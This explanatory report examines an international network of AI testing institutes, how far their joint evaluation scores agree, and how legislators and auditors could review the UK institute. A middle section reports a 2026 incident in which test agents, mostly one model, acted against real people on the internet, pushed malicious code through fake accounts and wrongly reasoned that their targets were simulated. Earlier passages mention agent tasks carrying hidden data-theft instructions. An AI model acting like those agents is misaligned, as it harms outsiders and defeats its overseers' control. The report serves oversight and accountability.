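A large part of the case for the Network is that a warning about an AI model should be harder to dismiss when scientists from several governments have separately reached the same conclusion. The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

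### From San Francisco to Seoul

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reported that the members signed a mission statement and reviewed their first joint test. The meeting also produced more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content. The members met again in Vancouver, and then in San Diego in December 2025, where they confirmed the Network's change of name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK and US institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the Network's new name to its priorities changing as the technology developed.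 The UK also became the Network's coordinator.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five unsettled questions, set out in the UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Few people would dispute the points of agreement. For example, testers should decide what a test is for before they run it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. The unsettled questions were harder, and included what testers should publish and how to test a whole AI product as opposed to the model inside it.

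The members had finished their first guidance document by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. They plan to work on AI agents next.

### Three institutes, one model, different scores

The members have published three joint tests. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They chose public sets of questions that the best models had nearly mastered, because they wanted to compare their own methods and were not trying to learn about the model. One set contained school maths problems. Another tested reading, and included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. These are the scores in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

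| Institute | Maths, % correct | Reading, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The maths scores at first differed by more than five points. The three teams swapped code and records and read through the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and allowed the model different amounts of text to work in. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points.

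The reading scores differed by up to 9.4 points because the three teams prompted the model differently. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. All of these are defensible ways to run the test.

The margins of error are the most worrying part of the table. Someone who saw only the British reading score would have thought it accurate to within half a point. The margins presumably account for random variation between runs of the same test, but they can't account for the choices an institute made before it started. If three well-qualified government teams can differ this much on a reading test, a single institute's score on a harder and more sensitive subject should have a wider margin than the institute reports.

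### Ten languages

For the Network's next exercise, which it presented in Paris in February 2025, Singapore tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. The Network's members translated over 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safety rules. Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

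In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade other models' answers, then had native speakers check the grades. The speakers disagreed with the grader on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15 per cent of Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin ones. Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the grader had passed the answer because of the warning. An institute without Japanese speakers could not have checked the Japanese grades this way.

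National differences also affected what counted as harm. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that one prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped would not have broken copyright law there.

The UK led a separate strand on cyber security, for which the members agreed on instructions and software (the UK's Inspect) before they began. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved time compared with the November test, when the teams had to work out afterwards why their results differed. This is the Network's own judgement, and it gives no figure for the time saved, but it is a concrete claim that cooperation made later work faster.

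### Agents

The most recent joint test, published in July 2025, covered agents, and every member except the US took part. In one part, on fraud and leaks of personal information, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The models could use simulated tools, such as an email account. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent requests in which a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data.

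Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the two models behaved safely in about 46 and 23 per cent of cases on average. Some failures were unrelated to safety, because the agent couldn't complete a harmless task. The automated graders disagreed with humans more often than in the language exercise, in 15 to 41 per cent of cases depending on the grader and the language.

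In the other strand, the UK, the EU and Australia ran the same hacking exercises on two downloadable models. They started from identical settings, and then each changed one setting at a time. The choice of exercises affected scores far more than anything else. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could produce barely helped. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered one model's average score on the easier exercises by about 39 per cent.

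Institutes can use such findings to decide which settings they need to agree on and which they can leave alone, but the findings will not stay true for long. These models stopped benefiting from extra text well before a million tokens, whereas the UK institute has since found newer models still improving at 100 million.

### Why agreement is a better sign than meetings

The Network can hold meetings even if its members learn nothing from one another, so meetings are weak evidence that cooperation produces results. Agreement between test scores is stronger evidence, because two institutes that test the same model separately will usually get the same score only if their methods match.

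The two measures already give different results. The members met in San Diego and Seoul after the agent exercise, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint test after it. A count of meetings would show steady cooperation over that period.

Test settings alone can lead two institutes to report different scores for the same model. In an invented example, both institutes ask a model the same 200 questions. Institute A sets no limit on answer length, and the model gets 160 right, or 80 per cent. Institute B limits answer length to save money. The model runs out of space on 30 questions, including 24 it would have got right, leaving 136 correct. B's marking program also rejects six of those because the model wrote "1,200" and the program accepts only "1200". B reports 130 out of 200, or 65 per cent.

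Suppose both governments have promised to warn businesses about any model that scores above 70 per cent. Only one issues a warning, and a company could fairly ask which government to believe. The scores alone don't show why they differ. B finds the cut-off answers only when the two teams compare their records. It then raises the limit, which brings its score to 77 per cent, and correcting the marking program brings it to 80. If the teams had only met to discuss their results, they might have attributed the 15-point difference to chance.

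Agreement between institutes is a sign of quality only if they ran the test separately. When Singapore runs a test for everyone, as it did in most languages, all the members end up with the same number whether or not their methods match. Institutes can also agree on a wrong answer if they share a faulty test. In the hacking exercises, the instructions for one task had the agent open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this spoiled four of one agent's ten attempts.

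### Who ran the tests

Adan and colleagues examined each member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU ran their own tests in at least one exercise. The researchers found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them.

Kenya contributed a lot to the agent exercise without running any of the tests. Its staff wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and translated and marked the Kiswahili tests. Singapore then ran the tasks using its own scoring method. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, isn't a member. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one strand of the work.

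Canada is rich and did much the same work as Kenya, so money can't be the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. Dividing the work may be sensible, since it would waste effort for all ten institutes to run every test. But a member that never runs a model can't confirm anyone else's result, so the Network has fewer independent checkers than members.

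### Five things to measure

A reviewer could judge coordination by five indicators.

| Indicator | What to count | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Members' published tests that follow the agreed guidance | The first guidance dates from July 2026 |
| Comparable results | Gap between institutes' scores when they run the same test separately | Up to 9.4 points in 2024 |
| Information exchanged | Findings that reached a partner in time to affect a decision | Ministers describe sharing but give no figures |
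| Duplicate testing avoided | Tests an institute skipped because it trusted a partner's result | Singapore ran most of the language tests for everyone |
| Joint response to an incident | Days between one institute finding a danger and the others hearing of it | The July 2026 incident would be a good first case |

Comparable test results should come first, because the value of the other benefits of cooperation depends on them. An institute can safely skip a test that a partner has run only if it knows its own test would have given much the same result.

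Information exchange is the hardest form of cooperation to observe. The minister Baroness Lloyd said in a March 2026 written answer, carried by Westminster Brief, that the UK institute shares information on AI capabilities with other countries, most closely with the UK's security partners. The institute has agreements with its US and Singaporean counterparts. A signed agreement is weak evidence that information is shared, though, and the US asked companies to hold new models back from British testers while its agreement was in force. A reviewer with security clearance could pick ten important findings and ask when each partner learned of them and what it did next.

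For the incident indicator, the reviewer could ask when the other nine members learned that agents in a British test had attacked real people and organisations, and whether any of them then checked that their own tests were properly contained. Several institutes use the same software, so a weakness in one set-up may well exist in another.

### What should the institutes tell one another?

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed information-sharing rules for the two institutes with the best access to the leading developers. Officials would ask whether a piece of information could contain a company's secrets, and whether it would help someone build more capable or more dangerous AI if it leaked.

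If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it with the whole Network by default. Thurnherr put testing standards, software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident and advice on running an institute in this group. Officials would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, and the results of pre-release tests once the model is out. They would normally not share test results before a release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber attacks on AI companies, or the companies' secrets, such as private data sets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They might still share these with a trusted ally.

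Her main concern was that companies would stop trusting an institute that passed on their secrets, and might then share less with it. Leaks could also show criminals or rival states what a model can do and how to make it do it. Her other worries apply even to harmless information. Sharing takes staff time. Institutes that adopt one another's methods may all make the same mistake, which she called a research "monoculture". And an institute that has announced its strategy to nine partners may find that strategy harder to change. So the fourth indicator should be interpreted with care, because some duplicate testing is useful.

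Thurnherr's scheme protects secrets sensibly, but it withholds the information partners would need most urgently. Suppose the British institute finds that an unreleased model can break into a common type of banking system. By default, Kenya's officials would learn this after the launch, when Kenyan banks were already exposed. The British institute could reduce the problem by sending a warning that named the system to repair but not the model or the method. That would reveal little to a thief and still give the banks a few weeks to repair their systems.

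The members have not settled the matter. The Canadian institute has since argued in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), that testers should be as transparent as possible. It wants them to report at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, and the limits of the result. It would still withhold sensitive material, such as questions about chemical weapons or ways round a model's safeguards.

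### What the guidance asks testers to do

*Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance from the Network (now abbreviated NAAIMES), is for outside organisations that test AI models for businesses and governments. It builds on draft guidance from NIST, and much of it reads like a response to the 2024 pilot.

Testers should always grade different models with the same criteria and the same grader, but they don't always have to give every model the same instructions. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should find the instructions that suit that model.

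Testers should adjust their instructions on different questions from the ones they use for the final score. The Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and serious mistakes. If a tester tries 50 versions of the instructions on the same questions and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustment and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, though it adds that the proportions matter less when there are plenty of questions. But if a tester has only 100 questions and keeps 25 for the end, a final score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

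Testers should also keep complete records, including the model's version, every setting and the company whose computers ran the model. The company is easy to overlook, but it matters because two companies can offer nominally the same model, and one may run a compressed copy that performs worse.

### Does the Network mainly produce documents?

Cooperation between institutes has had limited results. The members took 20 months to produce their first guidance, which covers only the simplest kind of test, in which a program marks a model's answers to existing questions. It doesn't cover agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, or how to interpret results, the subjects that worried governments most in 2026. None of the joint tests was meant to inform a decision about releasing a model, and anyone could download most of the models tested.

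The reply is that common measurement has to come first. Before the first meeting, CSIS advised the members to do a few specific projects well, beginning with a research agenda and then a shared approach to testing. It pointed out that ten governments with ten definitions of a "safe" model would make trade slow and expensive. That argument suits AI companies, and Microsoft funded the report, but it is still a good argument. The 2024 pilot supports it, because three institutes got reading scores nine points apart, and a company could easily have discredited a joint warning from them.

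The Network has followed some of CSIS's advice by keeping to a narrow programme and meeting roughly every six months. CSIS also wanted each member's influence within the Network to match its contribution, and hoped that the US would earn the leadership. Instead, the UK became coordinator, five months after the US did not take part in the agent exercise. CSIS favoured admitting new countries that could show they had something to contribute, but the Network still has its original ten members.

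The joint tests also improved over time. After the language exercise, members complained that seeing the automated grades could sway human graders, so Singapore separated human and automated grading in the agent exercise. It also used two graders instead of one. Testers who had only exchanged papers would probably not have noticed the risk of bias.

The case for measuring first was strong in 2024 and 2025, when the member institutes were running joint tests and learning from them. It is weaker now because they haven't published a joint test for more than a year, developers have since replaced every model they tested, and guidance alone can't show that the institutes' results have moved closer together.

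The members could easily check whether the guidance helps by repeating the 2024 pilot. The same three institutes would test one current model using the guidance, record their scores before seeing anyone else's, and then compare them. Following the advice to start with small trial runs and read the model's answers would probably have caught the errors behind the maths gap. The reading gap might well remain, because the guidance lets testers choose their own instructions when they want a model's best performance. To close it, the three would first have to agree on whether to measure the most the model can do or what an ordinary user would get from it.

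## Who reviews the institutes, and how could it be done better?

Repeating the 2024 pilot would show ministers whether three institutes can agree on a score, but not whether an institute spends its money well, admits its mistakes or answers questions from the people who fund it. Ministers, legislators and auditors should check those things.

### Reporting to ministers and Parliament

The UK institute is part of a government department, so Parliament mostly hears about it from ministers. In May 2024 a minister told the Lords that the institute reported directly to the science secretary, who would update Parliament "in the usual way", according to Westminster Brief. The minister said the institute would publish its findings where commercial secrets and national security allowed. Kyle promised both Houses further updates in a letter after renaming the institute in February 2025. Neither minister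 promised a date, a format or specific figures. "The usual way" means written answers, statements and hearings, which work well when MPs already know what to ask.

The reorganisation of July 2026 made it less clear which MPs should question the institute's work. Commons select committees, the groups of MPs who scrutinise government, mostly follow one department each. Until the reorganisation, one director general at DSIT was responsible for both the institute and "AI opportunities", according to an organisation chart in the National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025). The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, while Narayan, the AI minister, also works in the new business and science department. On 22 July, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked the new department for a full list of its policy areas, budgets and shared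 ministers, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026).

Byrne's committee also had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, on 7 September that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. The institute had by then offered the committee's staff a date, but it fell in the recess for the party conferences, when the MPs would be away. Byrne said the meeting was central to an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. He asked for an answer by 15 September and copied in Narayan.

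One slow reply is weak evidence, especially since the institute was changing departments and dealing with a security incident of its own in those weeks. Still, short of a formal summons, a committee can do little more than write a stern letter. Letters can get information, as when de Zoete acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that same month that his testers lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had written to Narayan three days before Byrne did (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what the government thought of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, what rules existed for reporting such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She didn't ask about the institute's own incident, although the institute had published a report on it a month earlier. In these letters,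 neither chair asked who had approved the conditions of that test or who would check the repairs.

### What auditors can do

The National Audit Office (NAO) audits government spending for Parliament. Its overview of DSIT summarises the department's finances, priorities and risks, but it is not a value-for-money study, which would examine whether a particular programme achieved what it was funded to do. The NAO did note that in December 2025 DSIT was still working out outcomes and metrics to match its objectives.

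A full study of the institute would be worth having partly because MPs could use it to check whether the institute keeps its promises. The Public Accounts Committee, whose MPs take up the NAO's findings, has already done this with its recommendations on the use of AI in government. In May 2026, DSIT's most senior official had to update the committee on six of them and admitted that most of the deadlines had slipped from early 2026 to the autumn or later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

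In the US, the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress, often at a committee's request. The Commerce Department's inspector general can also audit NIST, including the US institute. Either auditor could help answer Congress's question about the missing safety reports by finding out which tests staff completed, which reports they drafted and who decided not to publish them.

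Article 112 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires the European Commission to assess by August 2028 how the EU AI Office is working and whether it has enough powers and resources. The office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be reviewing part of itself, but it must report its findings to the European Parliament and national governments, which can question them.

### DSIT's rules for its own programmes

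In its first evaluation strategy, DSIT (2025) committed to registering every review it carried out and expected to spend roughly 1 to 10 per cent of a programme's budget on evaluating it. Every programme above £40 million, the threshold for needing approval from its investment committee, would also have a steering group to bring in outside challenge. For large or complex reviews that it commissioned, DSIT wanted staff to record the lessons within three months.

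One to ten per cent of the institute's £66 million would be £660,000 to £6.6 million a year. Even £660,000 would pay a small team to trace several cases from test to outcome. If DSIT counted the institute as a single programme, it was also well over the threshold for a steering group.

But DSIT no longer exists. When the Cabinet Office announced in July 2026 that it was taking over the institute, it explained who would be responsible for the institute but not how anyone would judge its performance. The Cabinet Office may be better placed than DSIT to do this, because it and the Treasury jointly run the Evaluation Task Force, which presses departments to review their programmes properly.

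Ministers have asked for more from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder. In February 2026 it published an AI framework with six priority areas and outcomes to 2031. According to Westminster Brief, when an MP asked how the government would measure progress, Narayan replied that UKRI would publish a delivery plan and update it regularly, keep a quarterly "balanced scorecard" (a set of indicators chosen so that no single one dominates) and hold an annual review. UKRI also lays its own annual report and accounts before Parliament, while the institute gets a few lines in its department's report and has no indicator of its own.

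The comparison is a little unfair to the institute. UKRI spent £10 billion in 2024–25, about 150 times the institute's annual budget, and funding research is steadier work than testing models that appear every few weeks. UKRI also scores itself, and a scorecard doesn't guarantee good control. The NAO found that UKRI could not yet combine its grant checks into a reliable picture of fraud and error. But a delivery plan with dates would cost the institute very little, and MPs who know nothing about AI could use it to ask why an item is late.

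### Who checked the July 2026 incident?

An institute's handling of its own mistakes is easier to judge than most of its work. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of the UK institute's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet, including a public software project. AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August, a week after the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs an agent went beyond its task, and staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempt failed because a maintainer of the software spotted it.

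The report is good as an admission. AISI wrote that it had allowed internet access on purpose and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. In some runs, a set-up error made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring, checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route, and an audit of past tests for similar behaviour that staff missed.

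The report is weaker where AISI judges itself. AISI described the episode as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, surfaced "in a controlled evaluation". An outside reviewer would probably have objected to the word "controlled", because the agents had been active for up to three days before anyone noticed, and AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

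On 23 October AISI published a longer investigation, and Anthropic published its own the same day. The two agree on the basic facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, which matches AISI's total of 10 when the one GPT-5.6 Sol run is included. Anthropic also replayed the test from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

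The two bodies differ on why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two possible explanations as improved training and greater awareness of being tested. A company that sells the newer models would prefer the first. In AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and that models from other companies did similar things. They advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model seems to think that nothing is real.

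AISI and Anthropic partly check each other, because AISI benefits if the fault lay mostly in the model and Anthropic benefits if it lay mostly in the test. Readers can therefore be fairly confident where the two agree. But neither is an outsider, and neither gains from asking whether the institute should have been running such a model with open internet access and its safeguards off, or whether Anthropic should have supplied it on those terms. Kumari called the work a "joint review", although each body describes its own review as separate.

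Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. An outsider could test that claim by running the records through those systems. If Anthropic is right, the institute should probably borrow the systems.

AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. Anthropic has also engaged METR to investigate four incidents in Anthropic's own cyber tests. METR has the right skills, but it is fairly close to AISI. It built its testing platform on Inspect, AISI's software, and both test models from the same developers.

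The scope of that review matters more than who conducts it. If METR examines only what the models did, it will be the third body to study the same records. It would add much more by finding out who approved the internet access, whether anyone objected, and whether the promised repairs withstand attempts to get past them.

After an incident in its own tests, OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding before it published the full technical report. OpenAI chose those advisers, which limits how much their involvement should reassure anyone. The institute instead published a frank report within a week, with an outside check to follow. That approach seems better for the public, provided that the outside check happens and the reviewer can publish it without the institute's approval.

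### What people have proposed

Byrne's committee, by then renamed, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs praised the institute's expertise but wanted a separate regulator with legal powers to check developers' safety claims and halt dangerous work. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. The MPs also held that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, what evidence they use, and what right there is to challenge the limits.

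That right of challenge would also help with reviewing the institute. A company facing a ban would hire experts to attack the institute's evidence, and they would soon expose a weak test. At present a company can ignore a finding it dislikes, so nobody has much reason to publish a detailed critique of the test.

The table sets this proposal beside others that bear on how outsiders could check the institutes.

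| Proposal | Who and when | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules for running a test and recording its settings | The Network, July 2026 | Adopted as voluntary guidance |
| Every member gets direct access to the models and leads part of a joint test | Adan and colleagues, 2026 | Not yet put into practice in a published test |
| Members share low-risk information with the whole Network by default | Thurnherr, 2025 | Unsettled among members |
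| The US publishes the level of ability that triggers a review of a new model | De Mooy, 2026 | Not adopted; the scheme is secret |
| A separate regulator, with the institute as its technical adviser | Byrne's committee, 2026 | Not adopted; the government has announced no general AI bill |
| Steering groups and review budgets for large programmes | DSIT, February 2025 | Adopted by DSIT, which has since been broken up |
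| An outside review of the July incident | AISI, August 2026 | Announced, with METR named as reviewer |
| An assessment of the EU AI Office | EU AI Act, 2024 | Law; due by August 2028 |

Only the steering groups, the METR review and the EU assessment would examine an institute's performance. The other five would change what institutes do, what they share or whom they serve. None of the eight would give institutes a common measure of success. The Network's guidance comes closest, because institutes are easier to compare when they record their tests in the same way, but a tester could follow all of it and still find nothing useful.

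### Panels that inspect NIST's laboratories

Since 1959, the directors of NIST (formerly the National Bureau of Standards) have asked the National Academies, the country's leading scientific body, to send panels of experts from universities and industry to inspect its laboratories. A panel typically spends a few days with one laboratory, hears from its scientists, looks at its equipment and publishes a report.

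The panels have usually asked how the laboratory's technical work compares with the best in the world, whether its staff have the skills its goals require, whether its money and equipment are adequate, and how well it gets its results to the people who need them. A review of an AI institute could use all four questions unchanged. A panel could also judge things that a citation count doesn't measure, such as whether the testers know how to get a model to perform at its best.

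The panels have limits as a precedent. They judge the quality of work but don't try to estimate what would have happened without it. They visit each laboratory only once every few years, and an AI institute might replace most of its tests between visits. NIST's director requests the review and NIST pays for it. Because the head of NIST is currently also the acting head of the US institute, the same person would commission the review and respond to it. Congress could avoid this by requesting the review instead.

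Finding panel members without a conflict of interest would also be hard, because so many experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them. In her letter to Narayan, Onwurah gave the example of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying post at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She asked whether some conflicts are too great to manage by having a person step out of particular decisions. Anyone who holds a post at a company whose models the UK institute tests should be kept off a panel reviewing it. But excluding former employees too would probably leave too few people who understand the tests.

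### Laboratories that measure the same object

National measurement laboratories, which keep each country's standards for quantities such as mass and length, have a more demanding system. Under a 1999 arrangement, one laboratory coordinates a comparison by sending the same object, such as a metal weight, to each of the others in turn. Each reports its measurement and a margin of uncertainty before seeing anyone else's. If a result looks wrong, the coordinator may ask that laboratory to check its arithmetic but may not say how far off the result is or in which direction. The coordinator then publishes each laboratory's difference from an agreed reference value, by name, in an open database. Governments rely on these comparisons when they accept one another's calibration certificates.

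A standard way to judge whether two results agree is to divide the gap between them by their combined margin:

E = |x₁ − x₂| ÷ √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two measurements, and U₁ and U₂ are their margins, each wide enough to contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. If E is 1 or less, the results agree within the laboratories' combined margins. If it is well above 1, at least one laboratory has understated its margin.

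The Network's first joint test can be scored this way. The UK institute's reading score was 73.3 ± 0.4 and the US institute's was 82.7 ± 0.3. The gap is 9.4 and the combined margin is 0.5, so E is about 19. If the published margins are narrower than 95 per cent margins, doubling them still gives an E of about 9. Even the maths scores, which look close at 94.8 ± 0.6 and 96.4 ± 0.5, give an E of 2, or 1 with the margins doubled.

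The two teams' margins left out the difference in their instructions, so a value of 19 doesn't mean that either was careless. A laboratory with that result in a comparison of weights would have to find the cause or admit to a wider margin, and publishing E would put the same pressure on an AI institute.

A model's score depends on how someone asks the question, whereas a weight has a true mass, but this difference need not prevent institutes from copying this system. Measurement laboratories also compare the hardness of metals, which is defined as the value a specified procedure gives when a machine presses a point into the surface. They agree on the procedure first and then find out how well each of them follows it.

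The more serious objection is that a weight hardly changes as it travels, whereas a company can alter a model without changing its name, and a model may have seen the test questions in training. Institutes could deal with the first problem by using a downloadable model whose files stay fixed, and with the second by writing new questions each time. They would be comparing their skills on a model that matters less than the latest secret one, but a team that can't get a repeatable score on an easy case is unlikely to get one on a hard case.

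### A minimum scorecard

An institute could report a short list of figures every year, and an outsider could check a sample of them. The list below is based on the proposals and precedents, and on the records an institute would need for any serious case study.

| Measure | Where the idea comes from | Latest known UK figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of important new models tested before release, and days allowed for each | The MPs' complaint that independent testers lack guaranteed access | 1 of 5 in September 2026; days not published |
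| Serious weaknesses reported, and share that fail to work on a retest | The MPs' call for independent checks on safety claims | Not published |
| Serious warnings sent, and share that got a dated answer | The MPs' demand to know who acts, and on what evidence | Not published |
| Agreement with another institute on the same test (E) | Measurement laboratories | About 19 for reading in 2024 |
| Quality of the technical work | National Academies panels | No panel report |
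| Days from an incident to a public report, and promised repairs that an outsider has confirmed | The MPs' call for compulsory incident reporting, applied to the institute | 7 days; repairs not known |
| Promises in the delivery plan kept on time, including replies to committees | UKRI | Almost two months to confirm one request |

Every institute could use the same definitions, but only E is meant for comparing one institute with another.

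Together the figures would show whether an institute has access to the models that matter, whether its findings are sound, and whether anybody acts on them. If it did badly on all three, its wider impact would hardly be worth debating.

### Secrecy, cost and gaming

Some of this information is secret, as institutes will point out, and publishing a list of unfixed weaknesses would help criminals. But institutes can publish a percentage without revealing their methods, and publishing the number of days a company allowed for a test would be embarrassing at worst. For the information that must stay secret, Britain could copy its Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who read classified material from the spy agencies and publish reports with the sensitive passages removed. A few reviewers with security clearance could do the same for the institute.

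Company secrets are harder to share with reviewers, because companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. The institute would need to add the reviewers to its access agreements, and a company might refuse or share less. The institute has already proposed letting METR examine an incident involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so some outside access must be negotiable.

Review is hardest to afford for the smallest institutes. One to ten per cent of the US institute's $10 million is $100,000 to $1 million, and the lower figure wouldn't cover even one full-time reviewer at the rate NIST budgets for a research scientist. The NAO similarly found that some of the government's accountability requirements suited small British public bodies badly, and it recommended looking for ways to simplify those requirements. Institutes could share a panel, and most of the figures in the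 scorecard come from records that a competent testing team keeps anyway. The comparison tests and outside checks would still be expensive, and an institute with a dozen staff might do only one comparison a year.

Gaming is the oldest objection. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and some delayed the start of the four hours by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff were ready.

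An institute could do something similar with the share of weaknesses that developers fix. Suppose it reports 40 weaknesses in a year and developers fix 28, or 70 per cent. If its staff stopped reporting ten of the unfixed ones, the share would rise to 28 out of 30, or 93 per cent, though those ten dangerous problems would remain. Publishing the total would expose this, since it would fall from 40 to 30. But staff could instead add 20 trivial weaknesses that developers fix at once, which would raise the total to 60 and the share to 80 per cent.

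People with enough time can learn to game any pair of numbers, so someone has to check the records behind them. A reviewer could pick ten test records at random each year, read them in full, and judge how serious each weakness was and whether the testers left anything out. Staff wouldn't know which records the reviewer would pick, so they would gain less by tidying up a few.

It would also help if ministers did not tie the institute's budget to any single figure. NIST has come close to this by attaching one target, a number of published reports, to its request for more money. If developers fix a smaller share of the weaknesses that testers find, they might have stopped listening, or the testers might have started finding harder problems. A minister should have to ask which before setting the budget.
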